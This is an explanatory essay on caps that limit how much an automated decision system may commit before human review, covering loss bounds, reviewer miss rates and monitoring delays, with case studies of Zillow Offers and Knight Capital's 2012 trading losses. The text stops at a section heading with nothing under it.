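# Caps on how much an automated decision system can commit before review

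## What a cap on cumulative exposure is and what it bounds

An exposure cap is a preset limit on how much an automated decision system may put at stake before somebody reviews it. A counter adds up what the system's decisions have committed, in money or another unit. When the total reaches the limit, the system stops until a person or body with the necessary authority has examined it and let it run again. Software now pays claims, places share orders, doses medicines and drives cars, often too fast for anyone to check a decision before it takes effect, and a cap is one way to limit in advance what it may do without review.

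The more familiar safeguard is accuracy-based monitoring, which means comparing decisions with later outcomes or known right answers and acting when the error rate looks too high. Monitoring may take minutes or months to reveal a fault, and the system keeps making decisions during this detection delay. A cap limits how much can go wrong in that time, whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

### Exposure, review and a refund system

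Exposure is the amount put at stake by decisions already made, measured in pounds, doses, vehicles, people affected or any other unit that tracks possible harm. It is different from loss. When a shop refunds £40 to a customer who had a right to it, the shop's exposure rises by £40, but it has lost nothing it was entitled to keep. A £40 refund to a fraudster raises exposure by the same amount. Both refunds count equally because the system cannot tell them apart when it pays.

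For example, a retailer's software might pay 600 refunds an hour, day and night, without human approval. Each refund can be up to £200, and the exposure cap is £20,000. If every refund were for £200, the cap would stop the system after 100 refunds, or ten minutes. In practice refunds average £40, so the system stops after 500 refunds, or 50 minutes.

The next step is a review, which is an examination by someone with authority to release the system, change it or shut it down for good. After a release, the counter goes back to zero. An employee who can only press "continue" is not carrying out a review in this sense, however carefully they read the screen.

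### Limits that resemble a cap

The £200 ceiling on each refund is a per-decision limit, so it does not cap the total paid across many refunds. At 600 refunds an hour, the retailer could still pay out £120,000 every hour for as long as the system ran.

A rate limit applies per hour or per day and resets when that period ends. Suppose the retailer replaced its cap with a limit of £20,000 a day. The two would work much the same on the first day, but the daily limit resets without anyone reviewing the system, so over 30 unattended days it can pay out £600,000. The system could also use up one day's allowance in the ten minutes before midnight and the next day's in the ten minutes after, paying out £40,000 in 20 minutes.

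Traders are used to an outstanding-exposure limit, which restricts how much is open at one moment and frees up room as positions close or effects wear off. The retailer might have one if its bank let it recall refunds for 24 hours and it counted only those it could still recall. Each refund would then drop out of the count after a day, whether or not it was correct, and the 30-day total could again reach about £600,000. Such a limit makes sense where closing a position ends the danger, but a refund is, if anything, a worse problem once it can no longer be recalled.

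The last of these related controls, the loss trigger, stops a system after a set observed loss, say £20,000 of confirmed wrongful refunds. It measures something closer to what the retailer cares about, and it never interrupts a system that is working well. However, it can't respond to losses that nobody has found yet. If wrongful refunds come to light only when the accounts department reconciles its books each month, the system can pay 432,000 refunds, worth £17.28 million at the average size, before any loss counts towards the trigger.

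### The bound on loss

The arithmetic behind the cap is short. Suppose that since its last review the system has made a run of decisions with exposures e₁, e₂ and so on. Let s be the largest loss that one unit of exposure can cause. The first decision then costs at most s × e₁, the second at most s × e₂, and all of them together at most s times the total exposure. If the stop were instant, that total could never pass the cap, C. Real counters and real stops lag behind the decisions, and the exposure that builds up after the true total has reached the cap is the overshoot. So:

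**loss before review ≤ s × (C + overshoot)**

For the refund system, s is 1 if a wrong refund costs the retailer its face value. Suppose the counter runs two minutes behind the payments. In two minutes the system makes 20 refunds of at most £200, so the overshoot is at most £4,000 and the loss before review is at most £24,000. This assumes that the system refuses any refund that would take the counted total past the cap. If it checks only after paying, the loss can be larger by one refund. With refunds of average size the overshoot would be £800, but the bound has to hold even if every refund is for £200. A retailer that could not afford to lose more than £20,000 would have to set the cap at £16,000.

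The worst overshoot is the lag multiplied by the highest rate of decisions and by the largest single decision, so a cap also needs a per-decision limit and a limit on the rate of decisions. Without the £200 limit per refund, a refund with a few extra zeros could go out before the counter updated. If the retailer made its software ten times faster without speeding up the counter, the worst overshoot would rise to £40,000, twice the cap.

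The value of s needs as much care. If every wrong £200 refund also costs the retailer £50 in bank charges and staff time, s is 1.25 and the bound rises from £24,000 to £30,000. If the retailer can always get half the money back, s is 0.5 and the bound falls to £12,000. An average recovery rate would give only the average loss, but the bound has to cover the worst case, including faults that nobody has yet imagined.

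### How often the system stops

A cap interrupts a system after the same amount of exposure whether its decisions are good or bad. The running time between reviews is the cap divided by the system's average exposure per hour, and the retailer's system averages £24,000 per hour.

| Cap | Running time between reviews | Reviews per 24 hours of running | Largest loss before a review (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
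| £5,000 | 12.5 minutes | about 115 | £9,000 |
| £20,000 | 50 minutes | about 29 | £24,000 |
| £100,000 | 4 hours 10 minutes | about 6 | £104,000 |
| £576,000 | 24 hours | 1 | £580,000 |

A retailer that wants to risk less has to review more often, and very small caps add many reviews for little further reduction in risk because the £4,000 overshoot does not shrink with the cap. Lowering the cap from £20,000 to £5,000 quadruples the number of reviews but cuts the largest possible loss by less than two-thirds. Reviews also take time. If each lasts ten minutes, a system under the £20,000 cap is idle for ten minutes in every sixty and loses a sixth of its capacity. The retailer must also pay the reviewers, who may be unable to keep up.

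### Stopping a system that nobody suspects

A cap works whether or not anyone knows that the system is wrong. A software update might make the refund system approve every request without producing an error message. Customers seldom complain about money they should not have received, and the accounts department would not reconcile the books for weeks. The system would still stop when the counter reached £20,000, as it did before the update, because the counter measures money regardless of whether the payments were right.

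The stop is independent, but the bound on loss still depends on a sound estimate of s and on other things that somebody has to get right.

The count has to be correct. If the faulty update also makes the software send each payment twice and record it once, the counter will show £20,000 when £40,000 has been paid out. A fault that corrupts decisions can easily corrupt the record of them too, so a counter that reads the bank's own record of payments is safer than one that reads the refund software's log.

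The cap needs a hard block, which the person or system it restrains cannot override. A soft block gives a warning that they can dismiss, and somebody probably will when a queue of customers is waiting. The refund software should not be in charge of stopping itself, for the same reason that it should not keep the count.

Finally, the cap bounds only the loss between one review and the next, so the review has to catch faults. If a reviewer misses a fault and releases the system, the counter returns to zero and the retailer could lose another £20,000. European rules on repeated execution in automated trading also keep a system off until a person re-enables it, so they depend on that person in the same way.

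### When reviewers miss the fault

Let p be the probability that a review catches a fault that is present. Take the worst case, in which the fault appears just after a review and every pound paid from then on is a pound lost. The first £20,000 goes before anyone looks. With probability 1 − p the reviewer misses the fault, and a second £20,000 follows. If each review is independent of the others, the chance that the fault survives k reviews is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the expected number of £20,000 instalments is

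1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

Expected total loss is therefore at most C/p, ignoring overshoot and taking s as 1. If reviewers catch the fault half the time, this bound is £40,000. If they catch it one time in ten, it is £200,000, and at one in a hundred it is £2 million. As p approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, and the cap only pauses the losses without limiting their expected total.

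C/p is also an average, so the loss in some cases is much larger. When p is one in ten, the fault goes undetected through 29 reviews in nearly one case in twenty, and by then the retailer has lost £580,000.

How high p is depends on what reviewers can recognise. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 of the 500 refunds in a batch and can spot a wrong one on sight. A fault that affects 10% of refunds will show up in the sample about 88% of the time, while one that affects 1% will show up about 18% of the time. The rarer fault is harder to catch, but it loses only about £200 a batch, so the expected total loss by the time a review catches it is about £1,100, against about £2,300 for the more common fault. The expensive faults are those that produce wrong refunds that look right, because a reviewer can check one of these refunds and still miss the fault.

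That kind of fault also breaks the assumption of independence, which is the weakest part of the C/p result. Reviews of one system tend to use the same people, checklist and screens, so whatever fooled the first reviewer is likely to fool the second. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and half are invisible to every reviewer. The first review catches half of them, as it would if p were one half for every fault, but later reviews never catch the rest. Over 30 days of running at the average pace, each invisible fault can cost £17.28 million. The expected loss across both kinds is then £8.65 million, whereas C/p gives £40,000.

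Milder versions of this problem also raise the expected loss. If reviewers catch half of the possible faults nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, their average success rate is again one half, but the expected loss is about £111,000. Averaging C/p over different faults always gives at least as much as dividing C by the average p, because the faults with low p run for so long.

Tightening a cap without hiring more reviewers may not lower C/p. Halving the cap doubles the number of stops, so the retailer's reviewers have half as much time for each one. If p halves as a result, C/p stays the same.

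### Scharre's "damage potential"

People were judging systems by what they could do before a human stepped in long before today's AI systems. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, defines "damage potential" as the amount of damage an autonomous system could do, if it failed, before a human operator could take corrective action. The report is about weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, but it makes the argument in general terms, starting with toasters, thermostats and cars.

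Damage potential depends on the hazard of the task and its setting, and on the time between failure and correction. A self-driving car, for example, is more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track. For weapons, Scharre added the speed of engagements, the weapon's geographic reach and its magazine depth, meaning the total ordnance it carries. These factors fit the loss bound fairly well. Hazard corresponds to s, while time and speed together determine how much exposure builds up. The magazine is a crude exposure cap. In Scharre's most extreme case, a failed weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ordnance, and it stops then even though no one has noticed the failure.

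Scharre distinguished systems by the kind of human control over them. A semi-autonomous system performs a task and then waits for approval before continuing. A supervised system continues unless a human intervenes, and a fully autonomous system leaves the human no chance to intervene in time. Supervision works only if the person notices the failure, understands it and acts before much harm is done. Scharre wrote that the steering wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic gives an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control". Supervision shares this weakness with a loss trigger. An exposure cap is closer to semi-autonomous operation, but with approval required after every £20,000 of refunds instead of after every refund.

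Scharre thought that testing could reduce failures in complex systems but never rule them out, which is a reason to keep the stops even on a well-tested system. He cited estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Most software errors are harmless, and we can't work out the chance of a serious failure from the count alone. His account of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific is a better illustration. Their onboard computers all shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but the tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

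The eight aircraft failed together because they ran the same software. Scharre argued that militaries must consider the combined damage potential of every weapon of one type in operation, since a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. If the retailer runs ten copies of its refund software, each with its own £20,000 cap and two-minute lag, a shared fault can cost it £240,000 before any review. A single £20,000 cap across all ten would reduce that to £60,000 rather than £24,000, because each copy can pay out another £4,000 before the shared counter catches up.

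He also said that human approval works as a safeguard only if the operator has enough information to make an informed decision, and that "merely pro forma approval" does not count. This condition is in effect a warning about p.

### Time and area limits in US weapons policy

Scharre had earlier led the working group that drafted the US military's policy on such weapons, according to a speaker biography, The New York Times' *Paul Scharre*. The current version, or at least the one in force until mid-2026, is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It calls for enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, along with other relevant constraints. A system that cannot do so must "terminate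 the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Scharre (2023) pointed out in notes on the text that the area limit was new, since the original 2012 directive had limited only time. According to the same notes, the 2023 text also loosened the testing standard by requiring sufficient confidence where the old text said that testing would "ensure" these things.

Like an exposure cap, a limit on time or area can halt a system even when nobody suspects a problem, and a person can then decide whether to restart it. But time and area only approximate exposure. If the retailer replaced its cap with a mandatory stop every 50 minutes, the refund system could pay out £20,000 between stops at the average refund, but £100,000 if every refund were for £200. For a weapon, the gap depends on how fast it can fire and how much it carries. The paragraph also applies to engagements and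 contains no running total across them. A commander could set a maximum number of shots as one of the "other" constraints, but the paragraph does not require it.

The wording may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, dated the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at about 3 September 2026. He wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order, warning of the risks of a rapid revision and asking what would mitigate them if the new text shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

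## Zillow Offers and the delay in accuracy monitoring

An organisation that monitors accuracy has to collect outcomes, estimate the error rate, test whether the rate has changed and raise an alarm if it has. A lender, for example, records whether each borrower repaid. This outcome is called a label, and the lender can compare it with its original decision because it shows what the right answer was. The lender then calculates the share of loans in a batch that went bad and judges whether a high share reflects a real problem or just bad luck.

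If 2% of loans normally go bad, a batch of 1,000 will contain 20 bad loans on average, but the number will often be as low as 15 or as high as 25 by chance. A lender that halts its system at 25 bad loans will repeatedly stop one that is working properly, while a lender that waits for 40 will take longer to stop a faulty one.

### A running score of the evidence

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, handles this trade-off well. It keeps a running score that rises with each wrong decision and falls slightly with each right one, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

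Suppose the normal error rate is 2% and the lender wants to know if it has risen to 3%. An error is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405, to the score. A correct decision is slightly less likely at the higher rate (97% against 98%), so each one subtracts about 0.010. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of correct decisions can't hide a later fault.

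While the error rate stays at 2%, the score drifts downwards and keeps returning to zero. At 3% it rises by about 0.0022 per decision on average. This average rise is the information per decision:

**0.03 × ln(0.03/0.02) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.98) ≈ 0.0022**

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. To keep false alarms at least 10,000 decisions apart on average, it is enough to set the threshold at the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2. The delay is then roughly the threshold divided by the average rise:

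**delay ≈ ln(10,000) / 0.0022 ≈ 4,200 labelled decisions**

This figure is cautious, because false alarms at that threshold would come millions of decisions apart. A lender that accepts a false alarm every 10,000 decisions could lower the threshold to about 3 and catch the change after roughly 1,000 decisions. The delay depends more on the size of the fault than on the threshold. By the same formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a quarter to the delay, but if errors rise to 2.5% instead of 3%, the delay grows to about 15,600 decisions.

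A system that makes 600 decisions an hour would collect 4,200 labels in seven hours if each decision could be marked right or wrong immediately. Few lenders, insurers or hospitals find out that quickly whether a decision was right.

### Waiting for labels

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". Card fraud comes to light after days or weeks, when customers report charges they did not make. Insurance claims can take months or years. Financial institutions also need time to check and approve new software. Solozobov notes that six months or more can pass between detecting a possible problem and confirming it.

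A simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) follows a mental-health classifier whose performance declines. An alarm goes off when precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) drops by more than 5%. When labels arrive instantly, the alarm goes off soon after the decline begins. With realistic delays for mental-health outcomes, which run from months to years, it does not go off before the simulation ends.

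Many teams try to fill the gap by watching things they can measure immediately, such as whether this month's applicants resemble last month's. This was little help in the same simulation. The three most influential inputs showed no detectable shift. The alerts that appeared were unrelated to how far performance had fallen, and some came before the decline had started.

Solozobov had more success detecting some kinds of change. He introduced artificial changes into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect measures detected every change that altered the mix of transactions, but missed one that altered only their relationship to fraud. No method that uses only the inputs could have detected that change, because the inputs looked the same as before. Fraudsters have every reason to create this situation by making their transactions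 look like everyone else's.

Another approach is to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. Solozobov warns that this tends to overestimate performance after such a change, because the scores are out of date too.

Indirect measures can also raise false alarms, because many changes in the inputs are harmless. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called D3M, which looks at how far predictive models disagree with one another. The paper reports few false alarms from harmless changes in tests on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data. However, models that learned from the same past data can agree with one another and all be wrong.

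Research on the problem is still fairly limited. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry writing, lists 45 works that aim to detect declining performance and only eight on monitoring with few labels or none.

### How Zillow came to raise its offers

In 2018, the US property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a service that used algorithms to price homes, bought them directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. Only the resale showed whether Zillow had paid the right price, so the company had to wait months for its labels. On a call with investors in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said the business had depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead.

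The company wanted to make money as a middleman, without betting on house prices. It therefore set a "guardrail" that the average return on the homes it sold, before interest, should stay between a 2% loss and a 2% gain.

In the second quarter of 2021 the return was 5.76%, well above the guardrail. US house prices were rising at a record pace, and homes had gained value while Zillow owned them. The company took this as a sign that it could afford to offer more. In the transcript of the *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), chief executive Rich Barton describes testing how sellers responded to different prices and says more of them accepted "as we improved our offer strength". The company had launched a new valuation model, the Neural Zestimate. Over that quarter the value of the homes it had contracted to buy rose from $511 million to $1.2 billion, and Barton said it was on track to reach its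 goal of 5,000 purchases a month.

The 5.76% figure was correct, but it reflected prices that Zillow had set months earlier. By the second half of the year, house prices were still rising, but much more slowly. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, later told investors that the company had decided to buy faster after its forecasts failed to keep up with rising prices, and that price growth had then slowed significantly. Zillow had responded to late results, so its correction suited the market of a few months earlier. Mike DelPrete, a property technology strategist at the University of Colorado Boulder, said in Bloomberg's *Zillow’s Zeal to Outbid for Homes Backfires in Flipping Fumble* that Zillow seemed to be making decisions "two to three months too late relative to the market".

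### The homes it could not sell at a profit

Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and sold 2,086. In the third it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* lists inventory of $491 million at the end of 2020 and $3.76 billion on 30 September 2021. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that borrowing under Zillow's credit facilities, most of which it had spent on homes, rose from $987 million to $2.67 billion in one quarter.

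On 18 October the company stopped signing contracts for the rest of the year. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter and predicted further losses of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth.

Prices then held up better than Zillow had feared. Zillow (2022) told shareholders in February 2022 that its fourth-quarter write-downs had been less than half the forecast. It had sold 8,353 homes that quarter, at an average loss of $24,738 before interest, and still had about 10,000 left. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report, gives total write-downs of $407.9 million for 2021 and attributes them to "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices" than the company now expected to sell them for. Some press accounts give $540 million or $569 million, apparently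 by adding the fourth-quarter forecast to the actual third-quarter write-down. Including staff, marketing and closure costs, the Homes segment lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

### Bad luck or bad bids

Barton's explanation was that house prices had proved impossible to forecast well enough. He cited the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and the record price rises that followed, and said it would be naive to assume nothing similar would happen again.

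Zillow's main competitor, Opendoor, did better in the same market. In Phoenix, Zillow listed about 250 homes at an average of 6% less than it had paid. DelPrete found in an analysis for Bloomberg that Opendoor's margins there had also shrunk, but it was still selling houses for more than they cost. In Atlanta, Opendoor's asking prices were 6.5% above what it had paid, compared with 1.3% for Zillow. This suggests that Zillow's bidding was at least partly to blame.

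*Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) reports another explanation from Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford. Owners know about noise, neighbours and other things that an algorithm may miss. Those whose homes are worth less than the offer are the most eager to accept it, so the buyer ends up with too many of the homes it has overvalued. Economists call this adverse selection. Seru also said that Zillow had bid more than its own model predicted for standard homes to compete.

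Adverse selection complicates accuracy monitoring, because a model can be accurate for homes in general and still overprice the ones a company buys. Owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high, so overestimates and underestimates don't tend to cancel out among the homes purchased. The annual report gives a median error of 7.26% for Zillow's public estimates of off-market homes. A public estimate differs from an offer, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it is large next to a guardrail of two points.

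### The limits Zillow had

None of the limits Zillow described to investors was an exposure cap. The figure of 5,000 homes a month was a target, and the guardrail applied to average returns, which made it a form of accuracy-based monitoring with the same delay.

Zillow's lenders limited how much it could borrow, with a combined maximum of $3.25 billion across three credit facilities at the end of 2021. These limits applied to outstanding exposure, so selling a home and repaying the debt made room to buy another without any review. Zillow could also seek funding elsewhere, and in the third quarter it began to raise more through securitisations, a form of borrowing backed by its homes. Barton and Parker did not mention an internal cap on purchases when they explained the closure.

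A shortage of builders may have been the closest thing Zillow had to a cap. The company said it stopped signing contracts to buy homes in October because it could not renovate them fast enough. By this account, the pause had nothing to do with price errors. Two weeks later, the board decided to close the business. The company may already have had doubts about its prices by then, so it is hard to know how much the backlog contributed to the decision.

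*Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reported in early November, after the October stop, that Zillow owned 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200. The company expected most of its fourth-quarter losses to come from homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. If a cap counted only completed purchases, the company would far exceed it after stopping, so a cap should count each home from the day the company signs the contract.

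Any estimate of what a tighter cap would have saved is hypothetical. At roughly $400,000 a home, Zillow's third-quarter purchases came to nearly $4 billion. At that pace, a $1 billion cap would have paused buying about every 24 days. Zillow wrote down about 7.5% of the cost of its inventory that quarter, which would be $75 million on $1 billion of homes. But the first review would probably have taken place in July, when the latest sales figures showed a 5.76% profit. Reviewers who relied on those figures would have let the buying continue, and might well have recommended higher offers.

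### A lender that waits a year

A simple lending example shows the cost of waiting separately from everything else that went wrong at Zillow. A lender's software makes 100 loans a day of £10,000 each, or £1 million a day. Defaults become visible after a year. A fault on the first day makes the lender lose an extra 3% of all the money it lends from then on.

The lender will have lent £365 million before it sees the first evidence of the fault, which will have cost it about £11 million by then. Better statistics would hardly help, because most of the delay comes from waiting a year for the first labelled loan. If each bad loan is a total loss, the fault raises the default rate from 2% to 5%, and the CUSUM formula gives a further delay of about 570 labelled loans, which the lender would collect in six days.

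With an exposure cap of £5 million, the software stops after five days. If the review finds the fault, the lender has lost £150,000. Each review that misses it costs the lender another £150,000. The loss bound is still £5 million, because a worse fault could lose the full amount.

### Reviewing loans before anyone has defaulted

On day five the reviewer has 500 loans to check, and none of the borrowers has had time to default. This is a serious objection to caps on decisions whose outcomes take a long time to appear. A reviewer who can judge loans only by defaults cannot catch the fault, and the cap only delays lending.

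The lender could ask experienced staff to underwrite a sample of loans again from the original documents, without telling them what the software decided. Suppose the software misreads payslips, so one in ten of the borrowers it approves is someone it should have refused, with a default risk 30 percentage points higher than normal. That would account for the extra 3% loss. A random sample of 50 loans would include about five of these borrowers, and an underwriter who reads the payslips should notice. But if the lending policy itself is out of date, perhaps because a large local employer is about to close, the underwriters will apply the same policy and approve the same loans. Their review, like Solozobov's indirect measures, would then show nothing unusual.

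Outside valuations can catch some of the mistakes that colleagues share. The lender could ask a competitor to price a sample of applications, or offer some of the loans to an investor to see what price they would bring. Zillow could have obtained such evidence very quickly. Bloomberg described a Phoenix owner who sold to Zillow for $531,300 in late September after Opendoor had offered about $504,000. Zillow listed the house ten days later for $505,900, then cut the price to $494,900. Another owner in the area had discussed listing a house with an estate agent for around $390,000. Zillow bought it for about $412,000 and listed it two weeks later for $387,000.

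A journalist picked these two cases, so they can't show how common such overpayments were. Kahn reports that Bank of America looked at more than 300 of Zillow's listings and found that the company would lose an average of 2% at its current asking prices. Zillow could have run the same check every week on a random sample of its listings. Asking prices can differ from sale prices, but they are available months sooner. In a boom, however, outside valuations may be too optimistic as well.

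The lender's remaining option is to pause for a month or two and see how many borrowers miss their first payment. If 1% normally miss it and the fault raises this to 3%, the first 500 loans would produce about 15 missed payments instead of five. That is strong evidence, but a pause this short reveals only faults that show up early. Waiting for the defaults themselves would take a year, in which the lender would lend £5 million instead of £365 million. Driverless cars raise more sharply the question of how much exposure it takes to show that a system is safe.

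### The cost of business forgone

Even short pauses are expensive. Suppose the lender makes 2% on its loans after normal losses and costs, so each day without lending costs it £20,000. If every review takes a day, the software lends for five days out of six. It is idle for about 61 days a year, which costs the lender £61 million of lending and about £1.2 million of profit.

In a year when the 3% fault occurs, the cap saves about £10.8 million if the first review catches it. On these figures, the cap saves more than it costs on average if the chance of such a fault is more than about one in nine each year. If reviewers often miss the fault, the chance has to be higher for the cap to be worth its cost. A lender might still want the cap at lower odds if an £11 million loss would ruin it, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

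The lender could avoid the idle days by reviewing one batch while the software lends the next, and stopping the software only if the review finds a problem or runs late. This would put up to £10 million at risk instead of £5 million, which may be a good trade-off for a lender with reliable reviewers.

Zillow would have faced a similar cost. At its second-quarter return, it would have forgone about $58 million in profit, before interest and overheads, for each $1 billion of homes it did not buy. Sellers who wanted a quick sale might also have gone to Opendoor during a review. If house prices had kept rising at the same rate, a cap would have looked like an expensive mistake.

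Zillow also needed to grow. Barton said the business could be consistently profitable only at a much larger size, so a tight cap might have made it unworkable. But the need for scale was also one of his reasons for closing it. He told analysts that Zillow could have fixed its forecasting in most markets, but would still have had to put too much capital at risk. The business might have survived losses like those of 2021 at its current size, but he was considering one 10 or 20 times as large. Zillow closed the business partly to limit its exposure, after it had already bought thousands of homes at the wrong price.

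### Faults too small for a review to find

A lender with a cap still needs to monitor accuracy. Suppose a different fault raises defaults from 2% to 2.3%, costing the lender an extra 0.3% of the money it lends. The lender loses an extra £15,000 on each £5 million batch, which contains one or two more bad loans than usual among 500. A reviewer has almost no chance of noticing, and the cap resets after every release. If lending continues every day, the fault costs about £1.1 million a year.

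CUSUM can eventually detect the fault because it accumulates evidence across batches. It needs about 42,000 labelled loans by the cautious formula, or 420 days of lending, on top of the year's wait for the first labels. The fault would have cost about £2.4 million by then. Solozobov also discusses newer sequential tests whose results stay valid however often someone looks at them, which suits a lender that wants to check every week, though they do not make the labels arrive sooner.

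Monitoring can also detect errors before a system reaches its cap if the system commits money slowly. Software that lends £10,000 a day would take 500 days to reach a £5 million cap, and its earliest defaults would be visible after 365 days. However, monitoring would miss applicants whom the software wrongly refused. They never get the chance to repay, so those errors produce no repayment data and don't count towards the cap.

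## Knight Capital's position limit that could not stop orders

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had evidence of a problem on its screens as soon as the market opened on 1 August 2012, whereas Zillow waited months for evidence that it was paying too much. Knight's software still kept trading unwanted shares for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to the software sending the orders.

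The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs the morning in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

The fault was in SMARS, a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100 shares each. An old routine in the router, Power Peg, had a function that in effect capped each customer order. It added up the shares traded so far and stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was complete.

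Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the function that counted traded shares to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded, but nobody was running it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and no one noticed the mistake.

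On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but this information never reached SMARS. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

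The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have helped little. Knight limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but this control did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the day's first auction, as these 212 had. Knight also checked orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not have caught the fault, because the customers' orders were genuine and the trouble began after they had passed the checks.

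### A $2 million limit and $6.65 billion of positions

When Knight's systems could not match a trade returned by an exchange to an unfilled customer order, the trade went into a holding account called the 33 Account. Knight had given this account a gross position limit of $2 million, which counts long and short positions in full. The distinction between gross and net matters here because Knight's long and short positions nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of only about $350 million. Knight was still exposed on both sides, because the 74 stocks it had sold could rise without a rise in the 80 it had bought.

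The gross total was about $6.65 billion, or some 3,300 times the limit. The router would have sent the same orders if Knight had set the limit at $20,000 or $20 billion, because no software compared the limit with the orders going out.

If the limit had worked but been too high, the position would have stopped growing near it. At that morning's average pace, a working limit of $200 million, a hundred times the real one, would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with the position at about 3% of what Knight actually accumulated. The actual position was thousands of times the limit, as one would expect if the limit was only a figure for somebody to look up.

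### What Knight's staff could see

Knight's main tool for monitoring risk was PMON, a screen that showed positions after trades had taken place. When the market opened, senior staff saw on PMON that a large volume of positions was building up in the 33 Account. The detection delay, in the sense used for Zillow, was very short.

PMON could not block orders and sent no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to know that the 33 Account's limit was $2 million to realise that the account had passed it. Its figures lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

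From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Orders for pre-market trading had triggered them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not review them, so nobody acted. The emails are weaker evidence of carelessness than 97 ignored alarms would be, but they did contain the name of the faulty routine almost an hour and a half before the losses began.

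After the losses began, Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, a sensible first guess when software goes wrong after a recent change. But the new code was the only thing keeping the old Power Peg code from running, so those servers ran Power Peg too and sent out more unwanted orders. If a hard block had stopped the router's orders from reaching the exchanges, this mistake would not have caused any more trades.

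The SEC noted that one of Knight's trading groups did have a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed profit-and-loss limits. This control did not cover SMARS.

### The rule that Knight had already broken

US regulators had already required a stronger control. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading venue. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, requires each broker to set financial thresholds in advance and reject any order that would exceed them. The thresholds must cover each customer's total trading and the broker's own. The checks must be automatic and happen before an order is sent to the market. A separate part of the rule covers orders that look like errors or duplicates.

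Brokers had to comply with the first parts of the rule by July 2011 and the rest by the end of November. Knight reviewed its controls and decided that they were good enough. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. A review of that kind would pass PMON, which was never intended to stop orders. The review did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

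In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday morning. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any of its other systems. Reviewers had found one fault but left the firm exposed to others. The probability p in the earlier arithmetic does not capture this kind of failure, because it covers only whether a review finds the immediate fault.

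### Counting orders before they become trades

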